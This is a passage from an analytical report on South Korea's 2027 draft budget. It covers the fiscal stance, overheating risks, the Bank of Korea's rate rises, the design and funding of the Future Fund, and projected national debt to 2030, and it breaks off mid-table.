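Spending growth doesn't account for the money the government takes out of the economy through taxes. The deficit reflects both spending and revenue, and it almost disappears in the draft budget because revenue grows much faster than spending. By this measure, the record budget would restrain the economy.

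A smaller deficit normally restrains demand because households and firms have less left to spend after tax. But in this case most of the extra tax comes from the soaring profits of chipmakers, whose customers are largely abroad. Samsung would probably not have spent much of that money in South Korea otherwise. When the government collects it and spends it on welfare or construction, domestic demand rises even though the deficit does not.

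Economists therefore try to remove temporary revenue before comparing years. The government estimates that 162.3 trillion won of revenue is above the ten-year trend, and it plans to put this amount into the Future Fund. This is about 5.2% of the GDP implied by its debt forecasts. Without it, the managed deficit would be about 5.3% of GDP. The 2026 budget assumed national taxes of only 390.2 trillion won, so it presumably contained little of the windfall, and its deficit of 3.9% of GDP needs no similar correction. The underlying deficit would then widen by about 1.4% of GDP, which is a much smaller expansion than the growth in spending suggests.

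This result depends on how much of the windfall will last. If about 120 trillion won or more of the 2027 revenue is temporary, the underlying deficit grows and the draft is expansionary; otherwise it is contractionary. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates the chip windfall at more than 200 trillion won, or about 7% of GDP, which is higher than the government's estimate. Treating all of that as temporary would put the underlying deficit near 7% of GDP.

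### How hot the economy is

An economy overheats when demand exceeds what it can produce, so that extra spending raises prices more than output. Critics of the draft budget argue that South Korea is already overheating or close to it, and that a large increase in public spending would add to demand while the central bank is raising interest rates to restrain it. The result would be higher inflation, higher interest rates or both.

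이 quotes Kim Woo-cheol, a professor at the University of Seoul, as saying that the economy is scalding rather than merely hot, and that a spending increase on this scale is inappropriate.

The growth figures support Kim. The IMF expects the economy to grow 3.9% in 2026, up from 1.1% in 2025. 이 (2026) reports in *한은, 기준금리 3.25%로 인상⋯7·8월 이어 올해 세 번째* that output rose 1.0% in the third quarter, compared with the Bank of Korea's forecast of 0.3%. Fast growth alone does not prove overheating, because an economy recovering from a weak year may have idle workers and machines to put back to use. But the IMF judged in November that output had risen above its sustainable level.

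Consumer prices support the same conclusion. Inflation eased from 3.1% in August to 2.8% in October but remained above the central bank's 2% target. Some of it came from higher energy prices caused by conflict in the Middle East, which a government can do little about by spending less. Core inflation, which excludes food and energy, was also 2.8%, so energy prices cannot be the whole explanation, though they do raise the cost of producing other things.

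The boom is also very uneven. Samsung and SK Hynix account for about half of the country's exports and half the value of its stock market. The IMF warned that the gains were spreading only slowly beyond the technology sector, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises Korea's 2026 growth forecast to 3.9% on chip boom* (2026). The small shops and first-time job seekers Lee described in his speech could well be struggling while national output breaks records.

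Inflation can still occur when growth is uneven. The Bank of Korea attributed October's price rises mainly to personal services and durable goods. Services such as haircuts and restaurant meals have little connection to memory chips, so their rising prices suggest that price pressure had already reached the domestic economy.

### Interest rates, house prices and household debt

The Bank of Korea cut its key interest rate to 2.50% in May 2025 and held it there for more than a year. It raised the rate in July 2026, for the first time in three and a half years, and again in August, to 3.00%, a few days before the cabinet approved the draft budget. It held the rate in October, then raised it to 3.25% on 26 November, while the budget was still in parliament.

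The bank attributed its November rate increase to stronger growth, inflation that it expected to stay above target for some time, and continuing financial risks, according to the full statement published in *'기준금리 0.25%p 인상'⋯황건일·이수형 위원 동결 의견* (이, 2026). It also said it would decide on the timing of further increases. Two of the seven board members, Hwang Geon-il and Lee Soo-hyung, voted to leave the rate at 3.00%.

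The central bank raised its forecast for 2027 growth from 2.9% in August to 4.1% in November. It had expected growth to slow in 2027 when the government drafted the budget, but expected it to speed up by the time the Assembly was about to vote. The spending increase might have offset a slowdown, but now looked likely to reinforce a boom. The IMF was less optimistic and forecast 3.3%.

The financial risks mostly concern housing. The Financial Times warned that a large fiscal expansion could worsen overheating when house prices in Seoul were high and household debt was growing. The Bank of Korea reported in November that household borrowing was increasing faster, both for housing and for other purposes. House prices in and around the capital were rising a little more slowly, but people still expected them to go up.

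The budget probably affects house prices less directly than consumer prices. A grant to a robot maker or a new electricity substation does not directly increase demand for flats in Seoul, although it may do so eventually by raising incomes. Household debt is more clearly relevant to the debate. If public spending worsens inflation, the central bank has to raise interest rates further, and families with large loans face higher monthly payments.

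The amount of debt the government sells can also affect borrowing costs. After it announced the draft budget, the yield on ten-year government bonds rose by 0.065 percentage points to 4.378%, even though the government planned to reduce net bond sales. Reuters took this as a sign that investors had expected a larger reduction. Kong Dong-rak, an analyst at Daishin Securities, said a bigger cut would have been better for the market. However, the rise is weak evidence against the budget because long-term bond yields were rising worldwide at the time.

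### How much demand the budget would add

An extra 93 trillion won is about 3% of GDP, but it would raise demand for South Korean goods and services by less than that. The GPUs described in the previous section come from an American company, local governments may not spend all of their share of the increase within the year, and some families will save part of a higher benefit. The 2026 supplementary budget had also raised spending before this increase.

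The Future Fund reduces the effect further. If the government had spent all the above-trend revenue at once, it would have spent another 104.4 trillion won. That money goes into the Fund's reserve instead, so it does not raise demand in 2027. Critics who compare the draft with a balanced ordinary budget and supporters who compare it with spending the whole windfall can therefore agree on the figures but disagree about whether the draft is restrained.

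In its November statement, the Bank of Korea lists higher government spending and better incomes among the reasons it expects the recovery in consumption to widen gradually. It says separately that demand will put more pressure on prices, but it does not attribute inflation to the budget or estimate how much higher interest rates would have to be because of it. There is therefore more support for the claim that the budget will add to overheating than for any estimate of how much.

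The boom also may not last long enough for the argument to apply. By late November share prices had fallen sharply because investors doubted that AI investment would pay off, and the IMF thought its growth forecast was more likely to be too high than too low. If chip demand weakens in 2027, the additional spending would arrive when the economy could use it. The government, however, based its case on the expectation that the boom would continue and pay for the budget.

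### Low potential growth and the promise of more supply

Lee mainly replied that South Korea has a longer-term problem than inflation. At the cabinet meeting on 1 September, he said the country stood at a crossroads between structural low growth and a recovery in potential growth, according to Xinhua. The planning minister, Park Hong-keun, compared public money to the water poured into a pump to start it, with private investment and growth to follow.

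Estimates of potential growth vary a good deal. The government assumes a rate of around 1% in its case for AI investment. The rating agency Fitch lowered its estimate from 2.1% to 1.9% in January 2026 because the working-age population is shrinking. Corinne Delechat, who leads the IMF's mission to South Korea, now expects potential growth to reach about 2.5% within the forecast period (김, 2026, *IMF "AI 투자로 韓 잠재성장률 2.5%까지"…통화·재정 '긴축' 주문*).

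All three estimates are well below the 3.9% growth expected for 2026. A low potential rate is a good reason to invest in new technology, but it also means the economy reaches its limit sooner. Lee's reply is therefore a better defense against the charge that the spending is wasteful than against the charge that it is badly timed.

Investment is an answer to the second charge only if it expands what the economy can produce. Delechat's estimate gives the government some support. The IMF raised its figure because of AI-related investment in machinery, construction and data centres, worth about 4% of GDP over the medium term, and did not count the productivity that firms might gain from using AI. But the government's 21.3 trillion won for AI and the megaprojects is only about 0.7% of GDP. Most of the new capacity presumably comes from companies that were investing anyway because chips are so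 profitable.

Building a factory also raises demand for workers and cement immediately, but it adds to supply only when production begins. *IMF总裁：AI狂飙时代，货币政策与金融防线如何重塑？* (葛, 2026) reports that Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, called the AI boom a demand shock at a conference on 3 December, the day after the budget passed. She said it was raising both growth and inflation, especially in Asian economies that supply the AI industry, and left open whether productivity would catch up with the demand.

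Much of the increase is not investment in this sense. The budgets for industry and for research and development rise by about 13 trillion won together, which is at most 14% of the total increase and about half the increase in welfare. Education spending may make workers more productive, but this takes many years. Lawmakers from Lee's party often defended the whole budget with arguments that fit only the spending on industry and research. At a meeting with the government in August, the DP's floor leader, Han Byung-do, said he wanted to concentrate the country's fiscal capacity on leadership in future industries. The Korea Times' *Ruling party, gov't stress active fiscal policy to boost growth* (2026) lists electric vehicle subsidies and free tuition at regional national universities among the plans from the same meeting.

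When the IMF lowered its forecasts for South Korea's debt ratio in October, the planning ministry saw this as a sign that its approach was already working through a "virtuous cycle", in which expansionary policy supports growth and growth brings in more tax. The Korea Times' *IMF lowers Korea's gov't debt forecasts on improved tax revenue prospects* (2026) also reports that the IMF attributed its higher growth forecast to semiconductor exports.

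Those exports depend mainly on foreign companies building data centres, which they would have done whatever South Korea spent, so the surge in tax revenue is poor evidence that government spending pays for itself. Public money still played some part in the recovery, since Delechat named both public and private investment among the causes of strong third-quarter growth.

### Protecting households from higher rates

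Lee called interest rate increases "unavoidable" and argued that the government should spend more to limit the pain they would cause. Higher borrowing costs hit poorer households hardest, and the central bank cannot exempt them.

But spending meant to protect people from higher interest rates can make further rate increases necessary. A family is no better off if its loan payments rise by more than the benefit it receives. Delechat shared Lee's concern but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Delechat argued that if the central bank has to contain demand alone, interest rates will be high and vulnerable households will suffer, so fiscal policy should help to restrain demand.

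The two positions are compatible if the government helps only those who need it and saves elsewhere. The IMF recommended support for the households that had suffered most, paid for within the existing budget. It noted that the poorest lose most when food and energy prices rise. Modest payments to poor families add less to total demand than a general increase in spending, although these families tend to spend whatever they receive. Lee's argument justifies this kind of help, but it does little to explain why spending on industry, culture and local administration should all grow by 20% or more in the same year.

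### The cuts inside the draft

The government also said that it had reviewed every programme from scratch, cut 38.6 trillion won of discretionary spending, and ended about 2,100 projects, more than a tenth of the total. Discretionary spending is the part that the government can set from year to year, unlike mandatory spending, such as pensions and grants to local authorities, which is determined by law.

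The cuts of 38.6 trillion won equal 5.3% of the 2026 budget, a large share for a government with so much new revenue. Ministries find it easier to keep an old programme than to defend closing it, and a boom removes most of the pressure to choose between programmes. If the projects were as wasteful as the government implied, ending them was worthwhile regardless of the economy.

The government put the 38.6 trillion won it saved into its own priorities, so the savings do not make the budget less expansionary. Total expenditure still rises by 93 trillion won after the cuts, which implies about 132 trillion won in new or increased spending. The cuts change what the government buys but leave the amount of demand about the same.

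Lee has cited a much larger figure, 107.2 trillion won of spending restructuring. The difference of 68.6 trillion won presumably comes mainly from mandatory spending, which the government can reduce only by changing a law or a formula. The draft changes the formula for local school grants, which had risen automatically with domestic taxes for 55 years. The government wants the formula to take account of the number of school-age children instead. Because chip profits are driving up tax revenue, the old formula would have given schools an enormous increase while the number of pupils fell.

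If much of the 107.2 trillion won comes from that, the figure mostly measures increases that the government would prevent. This is a saving compared with the old rules, but it is different from closing a programme. The proposed total of 820.9 trillion won already reflects the 107.2 trillion, so subtracting it would count the saving twice.

### What the IMF said

Both the government and its critics could find support in the IMF's remarks, partly because the IMF made them at different times. Georgieva met Lee Hyoung-il, by then the finance minister, in Bangkok on 17 October. *IMF 총재 "한국, 긴축적 통화정책·중립적 재정정책 조합 접근법 적절* (김, 2026) reports that Georgieva called South Korea's combination of moderately tight monetary policy and neutral fiscal policy appropriate. She also said that the Future Fund could set money aside without burdening monetary policy and act as a buffer if conditions changed.

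Two weeks later, at the budget committee's hearing of outside experts, the DP lawmaker Jeong Tae-ho made a stronger version of this claim. According to 이, Jeong said that the head of the IMF regarded the Fund as a very appropriate means of combining fiscal and monetary policy. Georgieva had praised both the policy mix and the Fund, but the mix she called "appropriate" was one in which fiscal policy was neutral, and she liked the Fund because it saved money. Neither remark endorsed the fastest spending growth on record. The planning ministry had described its own policy as expansionary three days before the Bangkok meeting.

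Georgieva had said that the IMF would discuss the details during its annual review in November. Delechat presented the results on 17 November, and they were less favorable to the government. The IMF now recommended a "somewhat more contractionary" fiscal stance to help contain demand, and further monetary tightening. Korea Pro's *IMF lifts South Korea growth outlook but urges tighter policy* (2026) treats this as a call for restraint in both fiscal and monetary policy. The conclusions are preliminary, and the IMF's executive board will discuss the full report in January 2027.

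Delechat was more cautious about the budget itself, saying that it might be less expansionary than its 12.8% growth rate suggested because revenue was rising so much. The IMF judges the stance by the structural primary balance, which is the budget balance excluding interest payments and the effects of the business cycle. The underlying deficit calculated above is similar, but it uses the managed balance, which includes interest. Delechat did not publish a figure for the structural primary balance in the 2027 draft.

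Delechat's remark is not easy to square with that measure. In structural terms, rising revenue makes a budget less expansionary only if the IMF expects part of the increase to last, because the calculation excludes temporary revenue. She may well expect this, since the IMF thinks that better revenue conditions could continue until 2030. Under the government's own division between normal and above-trend revenue, the draft is still expansionary, and spending would have had to grow less for it to be contractionary.

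The Korea Development Institute (KDI), a government-funded research institute, also urged caution about permanent increases in spending. In *IMF는 긴축, 국회는 28.5조 증액 요구…기획처 재정운용 '시험대'*, 김 (2026) notes that lawmakers were seeking more spending that same week, and by 19 November had requested 28.5 trillion won in additions to the draft budget. Spending would have grown by 16.7% if the government had agreed to all of them and the Assembly had cut nothing.

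## The Future Fund: where its money comes from and what it is for

The government planned to pay most of the windfall from the chip boom into the Future Fund, which many English-language reports call the "Future Response Fund". The Fund would start in 2027 with 162.3 trillion won. The government would spend a little over a quarter of this on projects in the first year, use a small part to reduce its borrowing, and save the rest.

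The government took about two months to draw up the plan. According to Financial News' *Cheong Wa Dae Says Future Response Fund Will Be Created* (2026), Ryu Deok-hyeon, the president's fiscal secretary, said on 7 July that the government would create the Fund through a special law. The planning ministry announced the main rules on 21 August. On 3 September the government sent the Assembly a bill to set up the Fund, along with amendments to the National Finance Act, which governs budgets and public funds. By then, 이 reports, there was broad agreement that the money should go into some kind of "fiscal reservoir", and the debate was about how to design it.

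### Above-trend revenue

The Fund's main source is above-trend revenue, which the government calls "additional revenue". mt.co.kr's *'Fiscal Reservoir' New Future Response Fund Established* (2026) reports that the ministry defines this as the amount by which domestic taxes in the next year's budget exceed their trend value. Domestic taxes make up most national taxes, including those on income, profits and consumption, but exclude customs duties. The ministry bases the trend on the average annual growth of actual collections over the past ten years.

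Suppose a country collected 163 won in domestic taxes in its last complete year, up from 100 won ten years earlier, an average growth rate of 5% a year. At that rate, taxes would reach about 180 won two years later, the year the government is now drafting a budget for. If the government forecasts 250 won for that year, the 70 won above the trend goes into the fund and the other 180 won pays for ordinary spending.

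The government puts above-trend revenue for 2027 at 158.5 trillion won, according to *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려* (임, 2026). Subtracting this from the forecast of 584.4 trillion won for all national taxes leaves 425.9 trillion. National taxes came to 373.9 trillion in 2025, so the lower figure implies growth of about 6.7% a year. This check is rough because some national taxes are not domestic taxes, but it suggests that the ministry drew its trend from 2025 and left out the boom of 2026. If it had applied the same growth rate to its estimate for 2026, only about 74 trillion won would have been above the trend, so the choice of starting year may have doubled the size of the Fund.

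The starting year will also affect how much the Fund receives later. Suppose taxes in the example reach 250 won and stay there. Once 250 won is the latest actual figure, average growth over ten years rises to about 8.5%, and the trend value two years ahead is about 295 won. The country then has no above-trend revenue, although it collects as much as it did in the boom. If the ministry updates its trend in this way, taxes will have to keep growing fast for the Fund to receive more money. NABO expects above-trend revenue to stop in 2029.

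The Fund's income is also far more volatile than total tax revenue. If taxes in 2027 fell 10% short of the forecast, the loss of about 58 trillion won would cut above-trend revenue by more than a third. The forecast could also be too low. NABO puts above-trend revenue for 2027 at 167.8 trillion won, about 9 trillion more than the government does. A review of the bill for the Assembly's finance committee warned that the Fund's revenue base was unstable, according to 권 (2026), *미래대응기금 세수 변동성 취약… 국회 재정통제성도 약화 가능성*.

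임 attributes the 3.8 trillion won difference between 158.5 and 162.3 trillion to deposits from special accounts and other items. It may also include savings from the new formula for school grants, which the government wants to put in the Fund's education account. Press reports often treat the full 162.3 trillion as above-trend revenue. Using 158.5 trillion instead lowers the underlying deficit estimated in the previous section from about 5.3% to 5.1% of GDP.

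### Excess revenue and the year-end surplus

Two other kinds of money can flow into the Fund, and reports on the budget often confuse them with above-trend revenue.

| Term | What it measures | When the government knows the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Above-trend revenue | Forecast domestic taxes minus their ten-year trend | When it drafts the budget |
| Excess revenue | Taxes collected minus the budget's forecast for that year | During the year or after it ends |
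| Year-end surplus | Money left over after the year's spending and amounts carried forward | After it closes the year's accounts |

If taxes in 2027 match the forecast exactly, there will be 158.5 trillion won of above-trend revenue but no excess revenue. In 2026, the government expected to collect 63.2 trillion won more than the supplementary budget had assumed, including 56.2 trillion in domestic taxes. 김 (2026), in *200조 넘보는 미래기금…‘쌓는 법’은 있는데 ‘쓰는 곳’은*, adds the 56.2 trillion to the draft Fund to get 218.5 trillion won, but stresses that this is only a sum of two figures. The government had not decided how much of the excess to transfer, and eventually only part of it went into the Fund.

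Unused excess revenue and money that ministries failed to spend become part of the year-end surplus. BizHanKook's *‘Surplus Tax Revenue’ or ‘Additional Tax Revenue’?* describes the order that the National Finance Act sets for using this money. The government must first settle what it owes local governments and schools, then put at least 30% of the remainder into a fund that repays the cost of past financial rescues. Debt repayment comes next, followed by other uses such as a supplementary budget. The Future Fund would receive only what is left after the required steps.

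These rules help explain why the wording became controversial. Officials spoke of "excess revenue" until the summer, then switched to "additional revenue". According to 이, they thought the old term did not fit because spending excess revenue requires a supplementary budget, and the government wanted to plan for this money in advance. Opposition parties and some tax experts complained that the new term undermined the principles of the National Finance Act, which gives priority to debt repayment.

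The complaint is weak legally. The rules on surpluses cover money that a budget did not plan for, whereas the Assembly votes on above-trend revenue as part of the budget and can direct it elsewhere. But the critics are right about the practical effect. If the government had forecast taxes at their trend level, the same 158.5 trillion won would have arrived as excess revenue, and some of what remained at year-end would have gone to repaying debt.

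Lee Sang-min, a researcher at the Center for Fiscal Reform, fears that the Fund will reward officials for deliberately forecasting too little revenue, because they could then collect the difference in the Fund. Financial News' *Criticism of the Future Response Fund as a "slush fund"* (2026) reports that Lee made this argument at a forum in August and compared the Fund to a private army. The incentive is probably weaker than Lee suggests, because the money would also go to the Fund under an accurate forecast if it were above the trend. The incentive is stronger in a normal year, when an accurate forecast would have put the same money into the ordinary budget.

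### Where the 162.3 trillion won would go

The government planned to spend 45.4 trillion won on projects in 2027, use 12.5 trillion to reduce new bond sales, and keep 104.4 trillion in the reserve. These amounts come from Financial News' *53 Trillion Won for Youth Housing and Regional Growth* (2026). The government would divide the Fund into five accounts. One would collect and manage the Fund's money. This report calls it the umbrella account to distinguish it from the government's general account. The others would pay for projects in four areas.

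| Account | 2027 draft (trillion won) | Largest new item named |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella account | 109.4 | Reserve, 96.9 |
| Regions | 15.3 | Grants for regional growth, 3.5 |
| Growth engines | 14.2 | Korean frontier AI model, 4.7 |
| Youth | 13.3 | Public rental housing, 1.4 |
| Education and talent | 10.1 | Talent growth funds, 0.7 |

The four project accounts hold 52.9 trillion won, of which 7.5 trillion is also reserve. Reports therefore give different figures for the money the government is holding back. The umbrella account's reserve is 96.9 trillion won, the reserves in the project accounts raise the total to 104.4 trillion, and the 12.5 trillion for reducing bond sales raises it to 116.9 trillion. Financial News also added the whole Fund to total expenditure and described the result as nearly 1,000 trillion won of fiscal capacity. That counts the 45.4 trillion for projects twice,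 because total expenditure already includes spending by public funds.

Besides the frontier model, the growth engines account pays for the free chatbot, the project to record factory know-how, support for AI data centres, new capital for KEPCO, and water for the southwestern chip cluster. Together these cost about 6 trillion won, so the Fund supplies more than a quarter of the 21.3 trillion won for AI and the three megaprojects. The account also includes 500 billion won to rescue stalled property developments, which are an odd fit with growth industries.

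The youth account would help people find a first job as well as a home. In the regions, the government would spend 1.5 trillion won building community centres and support smaller projects, including hotel construction and AI on farms. The education and talent account would pay for full scholarships at regional national universities and for student internships. Park Hong-keun, the planning minister, said the general account and other funds already covered welfare, administration and defence, so the Future Fund could concentrate on these four areas.

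Experts working for the Assembly's finance committee doubted that all the projects belonged in the Future Fund. 여 (2026) reports two of their examples in *빚 내 만든 저수지 vs 미래 종잣돈…162조 미래기금의 숙제*. The growth engines account would spend 350 billion won on electricity discounts that KEPCO had been paying for, and the education account would spend 527 billion won on improving the ratio of teachers to young children. The experts did not dispute the need for better childcare, but saw this spending as an ordinary running cost and noted that a similar programme already existed. 김 adds two smaller items, 5.7 billion won for the official residences of ministers and vice ministers and 100 billion won for allowances and incentives for staff of public institutions.

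The same experts found that 53 of the Fund's 129 spending projects, worth 18.2 trillion won or 40% of project spending, had moved unchanged from other parts of the budget. Another 17% of the money was for projects that the government had transferred and reorganised, and 43% was for new ones. Moving an old programme into the Fund frees the same amount of money in the account that used to pay for it, so the Fund would indirectly finance ordinary spending as well as the new investments that Lee emphasised.

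Ministries also seem to have faced little resistance when they asked for a share. 이 (2026) reports in *올해 초과세수 '50조원+α'⋯미래대응기금 얼마나 될까?* that 125 of 131 spending projects entered the draft with at least as much money as the ministries had requested. This is hard to reconcile with the government's claim that it reviewed every programme from scratch.

### Investment now and a cushion later

Lee argued for the Fund's first purpose, investment, at a fiscal strategy meeting on 13 July. He called this a "golden time" in which countries were competing for leadership in AI, and said South Korea needed a source of money for bold and continuous investment. Ryu gave broader reasons: potential growth was falling, the gains from growth were uneven, and the regions and young people needed help.

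The government also wants a cushion because tax revenue rises and falls with the chip industry. An official in the presidential office said in August that a responsible government should not spend heavily when revenue is high and stop when it is low. *靑 "미래대응기금, 책임 있는 재정운용 위해 조성…적재적소 투자"* (문, 2026) reports that the official saw some sense in using the money to reduce debt, but said that if revenue fell the following year, the government would have to issue more than 100 trillion won in bonds.

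Jo Yong-beom, the vice planning minister, said the government wanted a fund for this purpose because money in the general account has to be spent within the year, whereas a fund can store money like a "dam". A government can also smooth its spending without a fund, by borrowing less in good years and more in bad ones. The fund has to improve on that alternative, and its main advantage is that the money is available at once, without a new bond sale.

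The planned reserve of 104.4 trillion won looks large by recent standards. 김 compares it with the tax shortfalls of 2023 and 2024, when revenue fell short of the budget by 56.4 and 30.8 trillion won. It is about 1.2 times the two combined. But tax revenue is now much higher and depends more on two companies, so the next shortfall could be larger. The government also had no Future Fund projects to keep going in 2023 and 2024.

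The two purposes conflict when revenue falls. If tax revenue drops back to its trend, the ordinary budget loses nothing, since it never received the above-trend revenue, but the Fund's projects lose their main source of money. If the government keeps spending 45.4 trillion won a year on them, the reserve will run out in a little over two years, ignoring any investment returns. It then couldn't protect the ordinary budget if taxes fell further. The government could cancel the projects instead, but Lee promised continuous investment.

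김 looks to Ireland for a different design. Like South Korea, Ireland depends heavily on the taxes of a few companies. Its fiscal advisory council estimated that three corporate groups paid 46% of corporate tax in 2024, excluding one-off revenue from a court ruling about Apple. Ireland set up two funds that year:

- The Future Ireland Fund saves for long-term costs such as ageing. The state normally pays in 0.8% of GDP a year until 2035 and cannot withdraw anything before 2041.
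- The Infrastructure, Climate and Nature Fund supports public spending in a downturn, and may also pay for designated environmental projects from 2026 to 2030.

The Irish arrangement stops a government from using long-term savings to meet immediate demands. South Korea's reserve resembles the second Irish fund, and the draft has no equivalent of the first. That second Irish fund also combines a cushion with investment, so having two purposes is not necessarily a problem. A limit on how much the projects can take from the cushion protects it.

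Park Myung-ho, an economist at Hongik University, also accepts both purposes. At the August forum, Park recommended using the windfall for infrastructure that supports growth and for a buffer against crises, but warned against welfare and other spending that has to continue every year. Most of the spending on a bridge or a power line happens once, so the Fund can rebuild its savings afterward, while a monthly benefit would keep using money that could go into the reserve. Park's advice would make the two purposes easier to combine, but several projects in the draft do not follow it.

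It is also unclear how long the government expects the Fund to last. The head of the ministry's Fund task force told the forum that it would secure money for the medium to long term. A day earlier, the presidential official had said that the Fund was not meant to be permanent and would probably pay for projects over three or four years. A temporary investment programme could reasonably end after four years, but the next tax shortfall is unpredictable and could come later.

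### Taking money out

Under the bill, each ministry would submit a yearly plan for using the Fund's money. A review board would make the main decisions about running the Fund, subject to the Assembly's vote on the Fund's overall plan and to the discretion limit.

The government could also transfer money from the Fund to other accounts and funds to stabilise public finances. The Korea Times' *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund* reports that revenue above the benchmark goes into the Fund, and that the government can move money back to the general account when revenue falls below the benchmark.

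This test is clear, but a rising trend could make it easy to meet. In the earlier example, taxes stay at 250 won while the trend eventually rises to 295 won. The government could then withdraw money to cover a "shortfall" in a year when it collects as much as in the boom. A trend that left out exceptional years would avoid this problem, but officials would have to decide which years were exceptional.

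Financial News reports a looser rule for the umbrella account's reserve, which the government could use without a supplementary budget "when policy needs arise". The government could then act quickly in a recession, but it could also spend the reserve when there is no shortfall, which weakens the claim that the money is insurance. Kim Hak-soo, a senior fellow at KDI, proposed that the government work out how much ready money it needs and what it costs to hold, and that the law set clear rules for saving, investing and withdrawing it. A legal minimum for the reserve, for example, would force a government to defend any plan to go below it.

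Regional projects would have more time to spend their money. A public fund must normally spend its budget within the year. It may carry money into the next year only if it has already made a commitment, such as signing a contract, and could not pay in time for unavoidable reasons. *미래기금 지방 보조사업비 3년간 쓴다…회계연도 예외 더 길게* (이, 2026) explains that the government wants to drop the commitment requirement for subsidies from the regions account and allow a second extra year. Local authorities could then use money from the 2027 budget until the end of 2029.

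An official at the planning ministry said that construction often starts late because of design work or local objections to a site. Without the longer deadline, a local authority would have to return the subsidy and apply again. The ministry borrowed it from an existing special account for regional development. The longer deadline is sensible for buildings, but it also means that money the Assembly approved for 2027 may do little for the regions that year.

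### How the government would invest the reserve

The bill would let the government deposit the reserve with financial institutions, place it in trusts, or buy and sell securities, including shares and bonds, according to Financial News' *Expansionary Fiscal Policy for 1–2 Years, Then a Gradual Slowdown* (2026). Any returns would stay in the Fund.

The spending plan for 2027 is only slightly more specific. According to NABO's analysis, cited by 여 (2026) in *미래기금 103조 쌓고 국채로 100조 빌린다…예정처 "재정운용 비효율"*, the Fund would place 1 trillion won with the Public Capital Management Fund, through which the government raises and lends money internally. It would place the other 103.4 trillion with "non-monetary financial institutions", a budget category for institutions such as investment firms. These allocations show who would hold the money, but not how much of it they would put into shares.

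The minimum target return is the market yield on three-year government bonds, about 3.8%, which would be roughly 4 trillion won a year on the full reserve. The government could come close to this target by buying three-year bonds and holding them until they mature, so the target does not require much risk.

The government had not settled who would manage the money either. In September it said it would select a dedicated agency. On 27 November, five days before the vote, Park Hong-keun said the government would consider using the Pension Fund Investment Pool for a period, according to *박홍근 “미래대응기금, 연기금투자풀에 일정 기간 맡기는 방향 검토”* (권, 2026). The pool already invests spare money for public funds and institutions. If the government used it, it would not have to build an organisation in a hurry, but the pool's managers would still need to know when the government might want its money back.

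### Tax money in risky assets

Hong Woo-hyung, an economist at Dongguk University, objected that because the Fund could buy shares, the government was in essence borrowing to invest in the stock market and putting taxpayers' money into risky assets. *825조 예산, 미래기금 손봤지만…"빚 내 쌓는 구조 여전" vs "합리적 절충"* (박, 2026) reports the remark from the day after the budget passed, but the objection applies equally to the draft.

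Park had answered this kind of criticism in September. He said the government would invest the reserve in shares, bonds and similar assets to earn more than the interest on government bonds, and would use it as a buffer if tax revenue worsened. He also argued that if the government spent the whole windfall on repaying debt, it might have to pay higher interest when it next needed to borrow.

Shares have usually earned more than government bonds over long periods, which is why many public funds own them. But the government may need this reserve within a few years. A pension fund can wait for prices to recover after a crash, whereas a government with an urgent tax shortfall may have to sell at a loss. 김 makes this point and concludes that a cushion needs enough assets that the government can quickly turn into cash. Ireland follows the same principle, holding more shares in its long-term fund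 and mainly cash and high-quality bonds in its fund for downturns.

Korean shares would be an especially poor choice for the reserve. Samsung and SK Hynix dominate both the domestic stock market and corporate tax revenue, so a slump in chip demand would reduce tax revenue and the reserve's value at the same time. Foreign shares would spread the risk, though those of AI companies would probably fall in the same slump.

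Hong may have exaggerated what the government intended, since it could put most or all of the reserve into deposits and bonds. But a safe portfolio would weaken Park's reply, because the government cannot count on earning more than its own borrowing costs without taking some risk. The assets best suited to a reserve are also the least likely to deliver the higher returns he promised.

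## Deficit, national debt and the case for repaying debt first

The government planned to save 104.4 trillion won in the Future Fund's reserve in 2027 and to borrow about 100 trillion won for ordinary spending. The PPP and many economists thought it should save less and borrow less. The government wanted money it could spend in the next slump without selling bonds. Based on the draft's figures, holding the reserve instead of cutting debt would probably cost a few hundred billion won a year, far less than the interest bills politicians quoted.

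### The planned path to 2030

The managed deficit falls to 0.1% of GDP in 2027, but 이 (2026) reports in *‘관리재정수지’ 적자 줄었지만… 2028년부터 다시 악화* that it widens again from 2028. The government forecasts a deficit of 100 trillion won, or 2.9% of GDP, in 2030, according to 정 (2026), in *李정부 2030년 재정지출 1000조 시대 진입..국가채무 1700조 넘어*. That is close to the 104.2 trillion won that Financial News gives for 2025, before the windfall.

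The government has promised a managed deficit of no more than 3% of GDP and a debt ratio in the high 40s for 2030. 김 reports that it also wants the debt ratio that year to be at least 10 percentage points below the trend in its previous five-year plan. The deficit is forecast at 2.9%, so a few trillion won of extra spending or lost revenue would break the limit. The limit is not legally binding. The finance ministry gave up the idea of a legal fiscal rule in 2025, according to asiae.co.kr's *Finance Ministry Drops 'Fiscal Rule' for Managing National Debt Growth*.

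Most of the figures below for 2027 to 2030 come from 뉴스토마토's *2030년 나랏빚 이자만 53조…적자성 채무도 1300조 돌파* (2026). The debt figures and ratios for 2025 and 2026 come from Particle.news' *South Korea's Debt Burden Is On Track to Near 60% of GDP*.

| Year | National debt (trillion won) | Debt ratio | Interest on the debt (trillion won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, actual | 1,304.5 | 49% | 31.7 |
| 2026, after the supplementary budget | 1,412.8 | 50.6% | 36.5 |
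| 2027, draft | 1,519.8 | 48.3% | 42.8 |
| 2028, plan | 1,600.3 | 48–49% | 45.4 |
| 2029, plan | 1,659.1 | 48–49% | 48.9 |
| 2030, plan | 1,734.1 | 49.0% | 53.3 |

Official comparisons use the original 2026 budget as the baseline, with debt at 1,413.8 trillion won, or 51.6% of GDP. Some reports therefore give the 2027 increase in debt as 106 trillion won instead of 107 trillion.

In 2030 the debt grows by 75 trillion won, although the deficit that year is 100 trillion. The government presumably plans to cover the difference from savings, including the Fund's reserve.

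### Why debt grows while the deficit almost disappears

In 2026 the managed deficit is about 108 trillion won, and national debt rises by 108 trillion won. In 2027 the debt rises by nearly as much even though there is almost no deficit, because money paid into a reserve does not count as spending.

The draft moves above-trend tax revenue from the general account to the Future Fund, which leaves the general account about 100.1 trillion won short. The general account borrows that amount from the Public Capital Management Fund, which raises the money by selling government bonds. Meanwhile, the Future Fund places nearly all of its reserve with financial institutions. NABO's analysis of the draft describes this arrangement and warns that it could be inefficient, 여 reports.

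Subtracting the reserve from the debt solves the puzzle:

| | 2026 (trillion won) | 2027 draft (trillion won) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
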